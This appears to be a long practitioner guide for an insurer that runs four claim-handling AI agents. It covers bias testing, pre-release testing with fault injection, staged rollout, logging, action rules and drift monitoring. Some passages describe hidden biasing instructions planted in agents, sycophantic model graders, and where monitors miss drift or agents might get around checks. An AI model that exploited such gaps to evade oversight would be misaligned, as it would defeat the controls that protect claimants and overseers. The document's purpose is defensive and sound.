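The way agents communicate also affects how much bias they show. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked agents questions that couldn't be answered from the text. The right answer was to say so, and each of the two wrong answers relied on a stereotype. In some runs, the agents had to represent the social groups in the question. The table shows the share of conversations on one set of questions that ended with no agent choosing a stereotyped answer. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

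| Arrangement | Agents represent the groups in question | Agents have no group identity |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 86.4% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, cooperating | 84.3% | 93.1% |
| Four agents, debating | 77.6% | 92.8% |
| Four agents, competing | 26.7% | 86.5% |

A group of four agents is less likely to pass than a single agent, because a conversation fails if any agent gives a stereotyped answer. If four agents answered independently and each avoided stereotypes 86.4% of the time, all four would do so in only about 56% of conversations. The small declines under cooperation and debate therefore don't show that discussion made the individual agents more biased. The fall to 26.7% under competition is far too large to explain this way.

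Bias also increased when more agents could read one another's answers. With five cooperating agents on GPT-4o mini, 81.8% of conversations stayed free of stereotypes when every agent could read all the others' answers, compared with 86.9% when the agents formed a chain. For the larger Llama 3.1 model, the figures were 70.7% and 83.9%. If the insurer restricts access to its shared file for security, it may therefore also reduce bias.

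Nguyen and colleagues also report that communication between agents amplified stereotypes more than threefold. They measured this with competing agents running on a small Qwen model, a setup few insurers would choose.

The insurer should leave social identities, such as gender or race, out of its agents' instructions. This is easy to do, because an assessment agent doesn't need one to read a policy. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, kept agents' messages the same and changed only the gender or race that the agents claimed to have. On average, another agent accepted the message 6.7 percentage points more often from the most trusted identity than from the least trusted. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, tended to trust agents less when those agents claimed to be men or white.

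### One biased agent, or several

An agent may be biased because of its model, a badly written instruction or an attacker. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a bias to measure how much of it reached the final decision. The agents had to predict which students would fail a course. The researchers gave some agents a hidden instruction to favour either female or male students in borderline cases.

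They tried three designs:

- One agent makes the prediction.
- An explaining agent first summarises the patterns in the data for the predicting agent.
- The second agent's prediction goes alongside one from a conventional statistical model, which has learned from past records. If the two agree on pass or fail, the system uses the statistical model's figure. If they disagree, a judge agent decides.

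The score compares the system with and without the hidden instruction. It adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. For example, if the instruction favours women, and their rate falls from 40% to 30% while the rate for men rises from 35% to 38%, the score is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues write in their abstract that when all the agents are biased, the combined effect can exceed the sum of the agents' separate effects. Only some of the models support this in the results for the largest design, which used data from a mathematics course and a bias towards women.

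| Model | Sum of the three agents' separate effects | Effect with all three biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Only the result for Gemini 3 is clear, because the excess for GPT-5.4 is within the margin of error. In the second dataset, from a Portuguese course, Gemini's joint effect was 0.140 and the sum was 0.113, so its amplification mostly disappears. The mathematics test covered only about 79 students. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that biased agents amplify one another, but it does show that one model can be much more susceptible than another.

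The planted bias also had a larger effect when it favoured the group that passed more often in the data. With a single agent, the instruction to favour women had an average effect of 0.246 in the mathematics data, where women passed more often, while the instruction to favour men had an effect of 0.095. In the Portuguese data, where men passed more often, the instruction to favour men had the larger effect. An organisation that tests for bias in only one direction could therefore miss most of it.

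### Tracing a gap to its source

The insurer can look for bias in its own system with six steps:

1. Choose the groups and the measure, and decide how large a gap requires action.
2. Run matched cases through the whole system.
3. Find the stage where the gap opens.
4. Change that stage.
5. Test the whole system again with new cases.
6. After launch, compare real outcomes between groups at regular intervals.

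Matched cases are pairs of claims with the same facts and one difference that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's name. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its agents disadvantage people whose first language isn't English. It takes 400 past claims and has someone rewrite each letter in simpler, less correct English without changing any facts. It then runs both versions through all four agents.

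| Stage | Original letters that pass | Rewritten letters that pass | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 392 of 400 | 360 of 400 | 0.92 |
| Assessment | 353 of 392 | 320 of 360 | 0.99 |
| Fraud check | 342 of 353 | 307 of 320 | 0.99 |
| Payment | 339 of 342 | 304 of 307 | 1.00 |
| All four | 339 of 400 | 304 of 400 | 0.90 |

The overall ratio of 0.90 would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but it should be close to 1 because the facts in each pair are the same. Agents don't always give the same answer twice, so the insurer should also run the original letters a second time. If the two runs of the originals differ by only a few payments, the loss of 35 payments is unlikely to be due to chance.

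Most of the gap arises at intake. But pass rates alone can mislead, because one agent's omission may cause another agent's refusal. If the intake agent passes a claim but leaves out the sentence about when the leak began, the gap will appear at assessment. To check for this, the insurer can give the assessment agent the rewritten letter together with the claim record from the original letter. If the gap disappears, the problem lies in the record, and changing the assessment agent won't fix it.

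Suppose the intake agent has been asking claimants for documents they have already attached whenever a sentence was unclear. The insurer could use ordinary software to check the attachments against a fixed list. It should then retest with new pairs of claims, because a change can work on the old pairs by chance. It should also check all four stages again in case the gap has moved. The number of pairs it needs depends on how small a gap it wants to detect.

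Matched cases reveal differences in treatment, but they don't detect neutral rules that affect groups differently. If the insurer accepts only printed invoices, it will reject both versions of a claim with a handwritten invoice. Customers who can afford only small local tradesmen may have more claims rejected under this rule, and only a comparison of real outcomes would show the difference. The insurer should then ask whether the rule is necessary or whether a photograph of the repair would be equally good evidence.

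### Which remedies reduce bias

The simplest remedy is to remove details that an agent doesn't need. The assessment agent can judge a burst pipe without the claimant's name, age or sex. Writing style and postcode can still indicate a person's background, so the insurer has to test whether removing the details reduced the bias.

Telling the agents to be fair also takes little effort but is less dependable. Wu, Jiang and colleagues already did so in their ordinary prompts, and they instructed the judge agent not to let sex disproportionately influence its judgement. The hidden instruction still changed the results for several models.

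Mixing models doesn't reliably help either. All of Madigan and colleagues' groups used three different models, and some still became more biased. When Li, Gao and Wang combined two models, the preferences strengthened faster than with the better model alone but more slowly than with the worse one. They also tried adding an agent to re-evaluate the earlier judgements. For DeepSeek-V3, this agent lowered the score from 0.147 to 0.091, but the next agent raised it to 0.148. An organisation that adds such a check should therefore put it close to the final decision and measure the result after the last agent.

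The best-measured remedy is the statistical model in Wu, Jiang and colleagues' largest design. When only the predicting agent had a hidden bias towards women, the average effect in the mathematics data was 74% smaller than in the design without the statistical model and the judge. The biased agent could change the outcome only when it disagreed with the statistical model, and an unbiased judge settled those disagreements. When all the agents were biased, the reduction was only about 30%, because the judge shared the bias.

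That 74% refers to the effect of the hidden instruction, not to the total gap between women and men. The score compares the system with itself before the instruction, so any unfairness in the statistical model appears on both sides and cancels out. If the model learned from past decisions in which the insurer's staff wrongly refused one group's claims, it would repeat those refusals, and the score wouldn't change. The insurer should measure the statistical model's own gap before relying on the model.

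Having a person review refusals is a further safeguard, but people have biases too. The insurer can test its reviewers with the same matched pairs, giving each version to a different person, to see whether they narrow or widen the gap the agents produced.

### Getting data about groups

To compare real outcomes, the insurer has to know which group each claimant belongs to, and often it doesn't. It probably has customers' ages but no ordinary business reason to record their ethnicity or religion. EU data-protection law treats ethnicity, religion and health as special categories of data, which an organisation may process only under specific exceptions. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. The insurer's claims system probably isn't high-risk, so the insurer would need legal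 advice before collecting this data.

Asking customers to volunteer the information also has problems. Some will suspect that their answer affects their claim, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. The insurer could ask after it has decided the claim, explain the purpose and store the answers where no agent can read them. An analyst would then combine the answers with the claim outcomes and report only totals.

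Some organisations instead estimate a person's group from their name and address. Mistakes in these estimates make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large, the insurer pays 85% of one group's claims and 65% of the other's, and the estimates assign one in five people from each group to the other. The measured rates will be 81% and 69%, so the 20-point gap will look like 12 points. The estimate is also sensitive information that the person never provided.

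Matched cases avoid most of these problems because the insurer invents the differences between them and needs no data about its customers' backgrounds. They are therefore a sensible place to start, but they can't replace comparing real outcomes.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched court case about automated screening, Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to the Financial Express article *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's system and was rejected every time, sometimes within minutes.

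Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally but let the disparate impact claims continue, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The dispute is therefore largely about the kind of statistics this section has described.

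In June 2026 the judge rejected most of Workday's attempt to narrow the case. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, explains that under California law a company that acts as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct. The judge also let a disability claim proceed on the theory that the software could infer illness from gaps in employment. Workday says its tools look only at job qualifications and not at traits such as race or age. If the theory about gaps is right, excluding those traits would not be enough to prevent discrimination.

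The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs asked for class status in September in a case that could involve millions of people, and Workday opposed the request on 10 November. Workday also asked the judge to break up a provisional group of more than 15,000 people who allege age discrimination. The judge will hold a hearing on the class in March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

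Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that the case has no common evidence because its tools don't work the same way for everyone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog post about the filings, describes three features that came from two companies, were trained on different data and depend on each customer's settings.

Under the rulings so far, suppliers whose products score or reject people on a customer's behalf may face lawsuits even if they call the product "only software". They need to test for differences between groups and keep the results.

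If, as Workday argues in its defence, each employer's settings change how the tools behave, a supplier's general test can't show that one employer's version is fair. Duane Morris lawyers advise employers to audit outcomes regularly and to review their contracts for audit rights, warranties and compensation. Employers also need each applicant's score and the settings in force at the time to tell whether the software, their own settings or their recruiters caused a gap in outcomes.

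## Testing the assembled system before release

An agent's behaviour depends on what the other agents send it as well as on its own settings. The insurer therefore has to test its four agents together, set up exactly as it intends to use them.

### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

Suppose the insurer tests the intake agent on 300 forms, and it correctly enters "unknown" wherever the claimant left out the date of the damage. The insurer also tests the assessment agent on 300 complete claim records, and its proposals are right. When the two work together, the intake agent passes on an undated claim, and the assessment agent sends it back to ask for the date. The intake agent rereads the form and returns "unknown" again. The claim can go back and forth for hours, although both agents are doing what they did in their tests.

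Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* why short tests miss such problems. An agent's decisions depend on the messages and changes that have accumulated, so it may behave quite differently after several rounds than it did at the start.

Testing the whole system can also show whether interaction between agents adds errors. If each of four agents in a chain is right on 98% of claims and their errors are independent, the chain should get about 23 of 300 claims wrong. If it gets 45 wrong, the interaction is probably causing the extra errors.

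### What the test needs

The test should use the same models, prompts, tools, memory, access limits and approval points as the released system. The systems around the agents can be test versions: a database of past claims, a bank that records payment orders without paying them, and a mailbox in which a simulated claimant replies. The claims should run for many rounds, with late invoices and changed bank details, and the shared files should fill up as they would in real use. Staff need to run some claims several times because agents can give different results from the same starting point.

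Reid and colleagues call a test valid if it measures what it should and supports the decision people base on it. They distinguish five kinds of validity, which the insurer can turn into questions.

| Kind of validity | Question for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the test claims include handwritten invoices and undated damage, or only tidy cases? |
| Criterion | Do good test scores go with good results on real claims? |
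| Construct | If the test counts messages in which agents agree, does that measure coordination or only politeness? |
| External | Will agents that cope with simulated claimants also cope with real ones? |
| Consequential | What happens to claimants if the insurer relies on the test and it is wrong? |

Adding detail to a simulation doesn't establish whether its results will hold in real use. Reid and colleagues warn that a complex simulation can look realistic in general and still be hard to match to a particular workplace. The insurer can at least compare the test with last year's records, such as the share of forms that arrived incomplete and how long claimants took to reply.

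The test environment can also break. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested agents on healthcare administration, where some tasks involved a simulated patient. Because a login for the simulator was missing, every run of those tasks scored about 0.27 out of 1, and the agents appeared unable to do the work. Once the simulator worked, the main system tested did better on these tasks than on the other two types. Before blaming the agents for low scores, the insurer should check that a claim with a known correct path can succeed in its test environment.

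Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for the gap between test and reality by multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less trustworthy. With a factor of three, a rate of 0.5% becomes 1.5%, or 15 claims a day. The choice of factor is a judgement. If a test finds no failures, multiplying the observed rate would still give zero, so the insurer should instead multiply the highest failure rate that is plausible given its results.

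### Breaking one part on purpose

Ordinary test claims may never show what happens when part of the system fails. Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault and watching how the rest of the system responds. Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults at handoffs and in memory, tools and outside services, and recording whether the system contains each fault, amplifies it or recovers from it.

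| Fault | How staff create it | The system contains it if | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing agent | Switch off the fraud check | Claims wait, and a person hears about it within an hour | The payment agent treats silence as clearance |
| Corrupted record | Delete the field for earlier signs of damage | Software rejects the record | The assessment agent assumes there were none |
| Contradictory tool results | One weather service reports a storm and another reports none | The question stays open and goes to a claims handler | The agent picks one answer and doesn't mention the other |
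| Delayed reply | Hold back the bank's confirmation for two hours | The claimant receives one payment | The payment agent assumes the order failed and pays again |

The insurer should define containment before the test. A reasonable definition is that no wrong payment or refusal leaves the system, no false statement remains recorded as fact in the shared files, unaffected claims continue, and a named person gets a warning in time to act. Recovery also requires the affected claim to reach the right result once the fault is over.

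Staff need to compare the faulty run with a clean one to know whether the fault caused a bad result. The testing tool *AgentCheck* (2026) makes this comparison, holding every tool response constant except one. The insurer should repeat both versions several times.

Faults that remove part of a message deserve the most attention. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the communication between agents in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the work continued with no immediate sign of a problem. The share was 76.2% when part of the content was missing. It was zero when the evidence for the final decision arrived too late or not at all, because the missing message was noticeable.

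Zhou and colleagues can count a run as a failure if required evidence is missing, even when the final answer is right. This standard is strict, but it suits an insurer, which must be able to justify a refusal on appeal.

They also compared a simple chain of agents with a design that gave the evidence a second, direct route to the final decision. Under faults, the chain succeeded in 3.3% of runs and the design with two routes in 53.0%. Much of this difference comes from the choice of faults, since most of them occurred in a part of the chain that the second route bypassed. When the fault occurred before that part, the two designs differed by less than one percentage point. The insurer can still use the idea by sending the claimant's original documents directly to the person who approves a large payment, as well as through the agents.

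A system can produce a correct result even when it has failed to contain a fault. In a smaller experiment with the two-route design, every disturbed run ended successfully, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. Testers therefore need to read the records and handoffs as well as the payment order.

Results from other designs don't transfer easily. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* found that a hierarchy, with one agent above two that talk to each other, lost 5.5% of its performance when an agent made mistakes, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. But in Zhou and colleagues' study, a hierarchy did as badly as the chain. A worker agent may be able to correct another worker agent's mistake, but a supervisor with only one source can't replace a message that never arrives.

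These tests are still necessary with stronger models. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault and found that advanced models were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts because they followed them so strictly. The insurer's tests should therefore include a fault in its own instructions, such as two rules that contradict each other.

### How many runs are enough

The number of test runs needed depends on what counts as a failure. The insurer will see some wrong amounts in any large test and can estimate their rate directly. A serious failure, such as a payment without a valid clearance or a refusal that no person approved, should be so rare that the test may not contain one.

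The calculation for an agent's track record also applies to testing the assembled system. If *n* independent runs produce no serious failure, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all *n* runs without one. For 300 runs this limit is about 1%, which at 1,000 claims a day still allows ten serious failures a day. Lowering the limit to one a day takes about 3,000 runs without a serious failure.

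| Serious failures in the test | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 470 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,290 |

The insurer has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it keeps adding runs until the results look good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Requiring no failures can also reject a good system. One that fails on 0.05% of claims, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure.

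The runs must also be independent. Running thirty claims ten times each gives 300 runs, but if the result depends entirely on the claim, they count as only 30 independent runs. The upper limit is then about 9.5% instead of 1%. Repeated runs help find claims that the agents handle inconsistently, but the count in the table should come from different claims, in roughly the mix the insurer expects. That count should exclude claims with injected faults.

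Changing the system weakens this evidence. Reid and colleagues point out that a tester who rewords a prompt or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent. If the insurer tests the old version on 3,000 claims and the new one on 300, and sees no serious failures in either test, the upper limit on the serious failure rate is 0.1% for the old version and 1% for the new one. The old results are a reason for optimism about the new version, but the insurer can't add them to the new results.

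Full tests take many hours when people check the results. If a person needs six minutes to check each result, a test with 3,000 results takes 300 hours. Four agents that each change once a quarter produce 16 changes a year, and a full test after each would take 4,800 hours. Grouping the changes into four releases a year reduces this to 1,200 hours. During the test, the insurer can also reword its prompts slightly without changing their meaning. If the results change a lot, small edits to the prompts later will be risky.

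### Using models as graders

An organisation can save many of those hours by having a language model grade the results. Ordinary software should check whatever it can first, such as whether the amount paid matches the known correct amount. A model is more useful for questions such as whether a letter answers everything the claimant asked.

A grader that shares the agents' errors will overlook them, as in the tests by Kim, Garg and colleagues. Reid and colleagues warn that a grader may also be sycophantic, tending to agree with the system it is supposed to judge. For example, an assessment agent might explain confidently that gradual damage is covered, and the grader might accept this without opening the policy. The insurer can withhold the agent's arguments from the grader, as Anthropic does with its automated reviewer, and give it the documents instead.

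Reid and colleagues recommend checking the grader against human judgements of the same material, and again whenever the system or the grader changes. As with human reviewers, high agreement proves little when almost all results are good. The insurer should instead test the grader on a set with many known bad results and count how many it catches.

That share affects the calculation above. If the grader catches 60% of serious failures and finds none in 300 runs, the rate of failures it would catch is below about 1%. The true rate could therefore be as high as 1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%. The limit is higher if the known bad results are easier to spot than the ones the agents produce. People therefore need to check a sample of the results that the grader approved, as well as the ones it rejected.

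Staff can also fit the system to the grader by rewriting prompts until the scores improve. The insurer should set some claims aside and use them only for the final test.

### Releasing the system in stages

Real claims will differ from test claims, however good the test. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to a closed test with realistic conditions, then to a small pilot, and then to full use with monitoring. Each step exposes more people to possible harm, so before taking it the organisation should explain any result that conflicts with earlier ones. The insurer could also have the agents process real claims in parallel for a period while staff still make every decision.

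| Stage | What the agents do | Condition for moving on | Condition for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed test | Process past claims in a copy of the system | No serious failure in 3,000 claims, and every injected fault contained | An uncontained fault: redesign and start again |
| Parallel running | Process copies of real claims, with no effect | No serious failure in another 3,000 claims, and no more wrong amounts than staff | A kind of failure that the closed test missed |
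| Limited volume | Handle 50 small claims a day | 60 working days without a serious failure, the last 20 with normal oversight | Any serious failure |
| Wider autonomy | Handle more claims, then larger ones | New evidence for each increase | A serious failure, or more wrong amounts than the agreed limit |

The closed test should also include the matched claims for bias, the attacks on the agents and the planted errors for reviewers.

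Parallel running lets the insurer test the agents on real documents without risking a wrong payment. But the agents can't send their questions to claimants, so this stage doesn't show how claimants would respond. The agents and staff can also agree on a wrong decision, so a third person should judge the cases where they disagree and a sample of those where they agree.

Reid and colleagues note that a pilot, such as the limited stage, can hide coordination problems because people often supervise it more closely than they will supervise the finished system. If a clerk fixes a stuck claim every morning without reporting it, the system looks more reliable than it is. The last 20 days in the table therefore use normal oversight.

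The system's owner should write down these conditions before each stage begins, when nobody yet has a result to defend. Reid and colleagues also see a conflict between developers, who have a delivery date, and testers, who try to break the system. They recommend that testers either work independently or have incentives to find real problems. The system should return to the closed test whenever its model or prompt changes, even if the supplier describes the change as an improvement.

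### Do added rules improve behaviour?

Johnson and Naimi tested whether more instructions make an agent safer or more reliable, as organisations usually assume. They used 75 healthcare tasks in a simulation with 20 applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents. They ran agents with and without an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters, which set out how to plan, check and finish the work and which decisions to leave to people. They kept the model, tools and grader the same in each comparison.

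The tasks came from three areas: requesting a health insurer's approval for treatment, reviewing such requests for the insurer, and coordinating a patient's care. The table shows how many tasks passed every required check.

| Model | Task | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Requesting approval | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reviewing requests | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
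| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Requesting approval | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Kimi 2.7-code | Requesting approval | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Requesting approval | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coordinating care | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | Requesting approval and reviewing requests | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The procedure helped several strong models request approval, but elsewhere it often made no difference or made things worse. When Gemini reviewed requests, its average score fell by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 73 tasks, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 0.330 without the procedure and 0.333 with it.

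Johnson and Naimi hypothesise that the procedure helps only if a model has capacity to spare, because the model has to follow it while doing the task. They didn't test this by varying capacity directly. The hypothesis fits the weaker models' results, but it doesn't easily explain why Gemini gained on one kind of task and lost on another.

With the Qwen model, a single sentence telling the agent to reread every change and confirm that it had been saved did better than the whole procedure. Completed tasks rose from 2 to 4 of 20, and the average score rose from 0.431 to 0.590. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, as the paper's statistical test shows, but the sentence takes almost no effort to try.

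Case-specific instructions gave the largest gain. On tasks that involved requesting approval, Opus 4.8 completed 17 of 25 when it also received a description of what the finished work had to contain, based on the patient's records and published standards. Without the case-specific facts, it completed 12. But Johnson and Naimi had refined the descriptions using failures on the same 25 tasks. They later froze the descriptions to prevent further adjustment, but reran the same tasks instead of using new ones. On tasks that involved coordinating care, the agent completed 10 with the descriptions and 14 with the general procedure, although the simulated patient had changed between the two tests.

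The procedure contained one of the harmful rules, an instruction to bring each case to its correct final status, which encouraged one model to submit requests it should have held back. Telling the model it could disagree with the recommendation to submit changed nothing. When the procedure was reworded so that refusing, gathering more information and passing the case on each counted as a complete outcome, the model solved the most stubborn of these tasks. This supports the line in the insurer's purpose statement that a claim passed to a handler counts as finished work, though Johnson and Naimi didn't check whether the new wording led to too many refusals.

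Johnson and Naimi's study is small, and most comparisons use one attempt per task. When they repeated five borderline tasks, two results changed. They also tested only text added to the prompt of an agent working alone. Their full framework has 26 parts, including human approval and enforced policies, and the general procedure covered eight of them fully and four partly. The results therefore provide little evidence about controls that software enforces. In Voroshilov's experiment, a check before sending stopped every bad email even though the agent's instructions were vague.

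The insurer can test each of its own rules in the same paired way, by running 300 claims with and without the rule. If the rule corrects 12 claims and introduces errors in 3, it probably helps. If it corrects 5 and introduces errors in 3, the difference could easily be chance, and the insurer needs more claims or a better reason to keep the rule. A rule that prevents a rare but serious failure may be worth keeping even if it corrects nothing in 300 ordinary claims. Fault injection is the better way to test such a rule.

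## Monitoring, stopping and investigating agents in operation

Tests cover only the claims that staff thought to include. Once the agents handle real claims, the insurer has to notice when something goes wrong, stop the agents without abandoning its customers, and work out what happened. It needs good records for all three.

### What to record at each step

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point where it fails, but an agent can carry on silently and produce a wrong result at the end, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. The insurer therefore has to record every step, including those that seemed to go well.

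| What to record | Example from the burst pipe claim | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Assessment agent, copy 7, with its model and prompt versions | Which running copy acted, and how staff had configured it |
| Principal | The insurer, with the head of claims as owner | On whose authority the agent acted |
| Input | The claim record as it stood at 10:02 | What the agent knew when it acted |
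| Action | Looked up the clause on gradual damage | What the agent did, including its searches |
| Tool result | The text of the clause, with no error | Whether the tool or the agent was wrong |
| Handoff | Proposed decision, sent to the fraud check at 10:04 | Where a mistake went next |
| Rule checks | No rule objected; rule set 12 | Whether a control failed or didn't exist |

Agents' inputs are easy to leave out of records because they are long. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected full records of 220 failed runs and used an investigating agent to identify which agent and which step caused each failure. With the full record, the investigating agent named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%.

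Separate logs for each agent, even good ones, aren't enough to reconstruct what happened, because the relevant information is spread across several agents. Suppose the assessment agent opens the claim record at 10:02. At 10:03 the intake agent adds the claimant's remark that the wall had felt damp since spring, and at 10:04 the assessment agent proposes full payment. The intake agent's log shows that it recorded the remark, and the assessment agent's log shows that it read the claim record before deciding. Both logs are accurate, but together they suggest that the assessment agent ignored the remark. Only a joint log, with a shared clock and the version of each file, shows that the remark was added after the assessment agent opened the record.

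Storing all this is cheap. At 20 steps per claim and 50 kilobytes per step, the insurer adds about one gigabyte a day. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the log will contain bank details and photographs of people's homes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) suggests splitting the log in two. Auditors would have broad access to the record of which agent did what and which rules applied, but only people investigating an incident could open the contents.

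### Rules for sequences of actions

The insurer lets its intake agent update a claimant's bank details and its payment agent pay cleared claims. A thief who has broken into a claimant's email account can use both permissions to steal a payment by requesting a change of bank account. If the change is made before the fraud check, even the clearance will list the thief's account. The insurer would never want this sequence of steps, although each one is within the agents' permissions.

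Kaptein and colleagues describe a rule that can catch this as a function of four things:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1

- *A* is the agent, including its owner and registered purpose.
- *P* is its path, meaning the steps it has completed on this task.
- *s* is the action it proposes to take next, with the data it would use.
- Σ is the shared state, which holds relevant facts about what other agents have done.

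The result is the probability that the next action would break the rule. The same inputs must give the same result, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. Ordinary access control is a special case that depends only on the agent and the type of action. An instruction in a prompt isn't a rule in this sense, because it makes a forbidden action less likely but can't block it.

The software can keep a mark on each claim in the shared state to show whether the bank account is confirmed. A change of account sets the mark to "unconfirmed", and a phone call to the customer's existing number clears it. If the next action is a payment and the account is unconfirmed, the function returns 1 and the payment stops. Otherwise it returns 0. The rule needs the shared state because the intake agent changed the account, and that change doesn't appear in the payment agent's own path.

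| Order of events | Account at the time of payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance, payment | Unchanged | 0: the payment goes out |
| Account change, clearance, payment | Unconfirmed | 1: the payment stops |
| Account change, phone call, clearance, payment | Confirmed | 0: the payment goes out |
| Phone call, account change, clearance, payment | Unconfirmed | 1: the payment stops |

The last two rows contain the same events in a different order. A list of permissions can't tell them apart.

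Some rules give a value between 0 and 1, such as a rule whose value rises with the sensitivity of the data an agent has read. Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of several rules as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is meant to be the probability that the action breaks at least one of them. Ten rules that each give 0.05 produce a combined score of 40%. But the formula is only correct if the rules are independent. If the same unusual invoice triggers all ten, the true probability could be close to 5%, and the insurer would hold up many harmless claims. Kaptein and colleagues also concede that scores in current systems often express how serious a concern is, not a measured probability. The insurer can avoid both problems by using yes-or-no rules wherever possible.

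They recommend running each new rule for a while without letting it stop anything. If the bank account rule flags 12 payments a day in this trial, the insurer knows how many phone calls it has to staff. They also want agents to stop if the checking software itself fails, at least where regulation requires guarantees. The insurer's payments would then wait until the software works again.

An organisation can check each action beforehand only if it controls the software around the agent. If a supplier provides only logs, the customer can discover violations only afterwards. An agent that can write and run its own programs may also get around the check, which is a good reason not to give the insurer's four agents that ability. The framework is a proposal that the paper does not test with experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing this kind of software.

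### Watching for drift

An agent can change its behaviour a great deal without breaking any rule. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for monitoring such changes. For each goal an agent works towards, the framework keeps a baseline of its usual behaviour, such as how often it uses each tool and in what order. It then compares recent behaviour with the baseline for the same goal, so that an agent with a new assignment doesn't set off an alarm merely by working differently.

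One of its measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which shows how much two sets of percentages differ. For each action, let *p* be its old share, *q* its new share and *m* the average of the two. The divergence is half the sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + *q* log₂(*q*/*m*) over all the actions. It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if no action occurs in both.

| Assessment agent's action | Baseline | This week |
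|---|---|---|
| Opens the policy wording | 60% | 65% |
| Opens the claimant's documents | 30% | 34% |
| Refers the claim to a handler | 10% | 1% |

The divergence here is only about 0.03, although the agent has almost stopped referring doubtful claims. An alarm set at 0.1 would not go off. MI9 adjusts its thresholds to past variation, which might help, but the insurer should also chart the few rates it cares about most. It should keep a fixed baseline from the time of release, because a baseline that is updated with recent behaviour will move with a slow drift and never reveal it.

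Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 simulated scenarios, alongside two combinations of existing monitoring and policy software.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry with Open Policy Agent | LangSmith with Open Policy Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
| Violations with an early warning | 67% | 34% | 11% |
| Attempts blocked | 58% | 12% | 2% |

MI9 detected almost every violation but blocked little more than half of the attempts, so even if these figures are accurate, an organisation would still need a way to undo damage. The figures are weak evidence because Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results, and real agents are messier than simulated ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs validation in live systems.

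They also report a false positive rate of 0.0121%, but they define it as the share of alarms that were false. To plan its staffing, an organisation needs to know instead what share of harmless steps set off an alarm.

Suppose the insurer's agents take 20,000 steps a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, or about 100 a day. If it also catches four of the day's five real problems, fewer than 4% of its alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them takes staff almost nine hours a day, and they will soon start closing alarms unread. The insurer can reduce this load by grouping alarms about the same claim, or by holding a payment that triggers a minor alarm until a clerk checks it in the evening.

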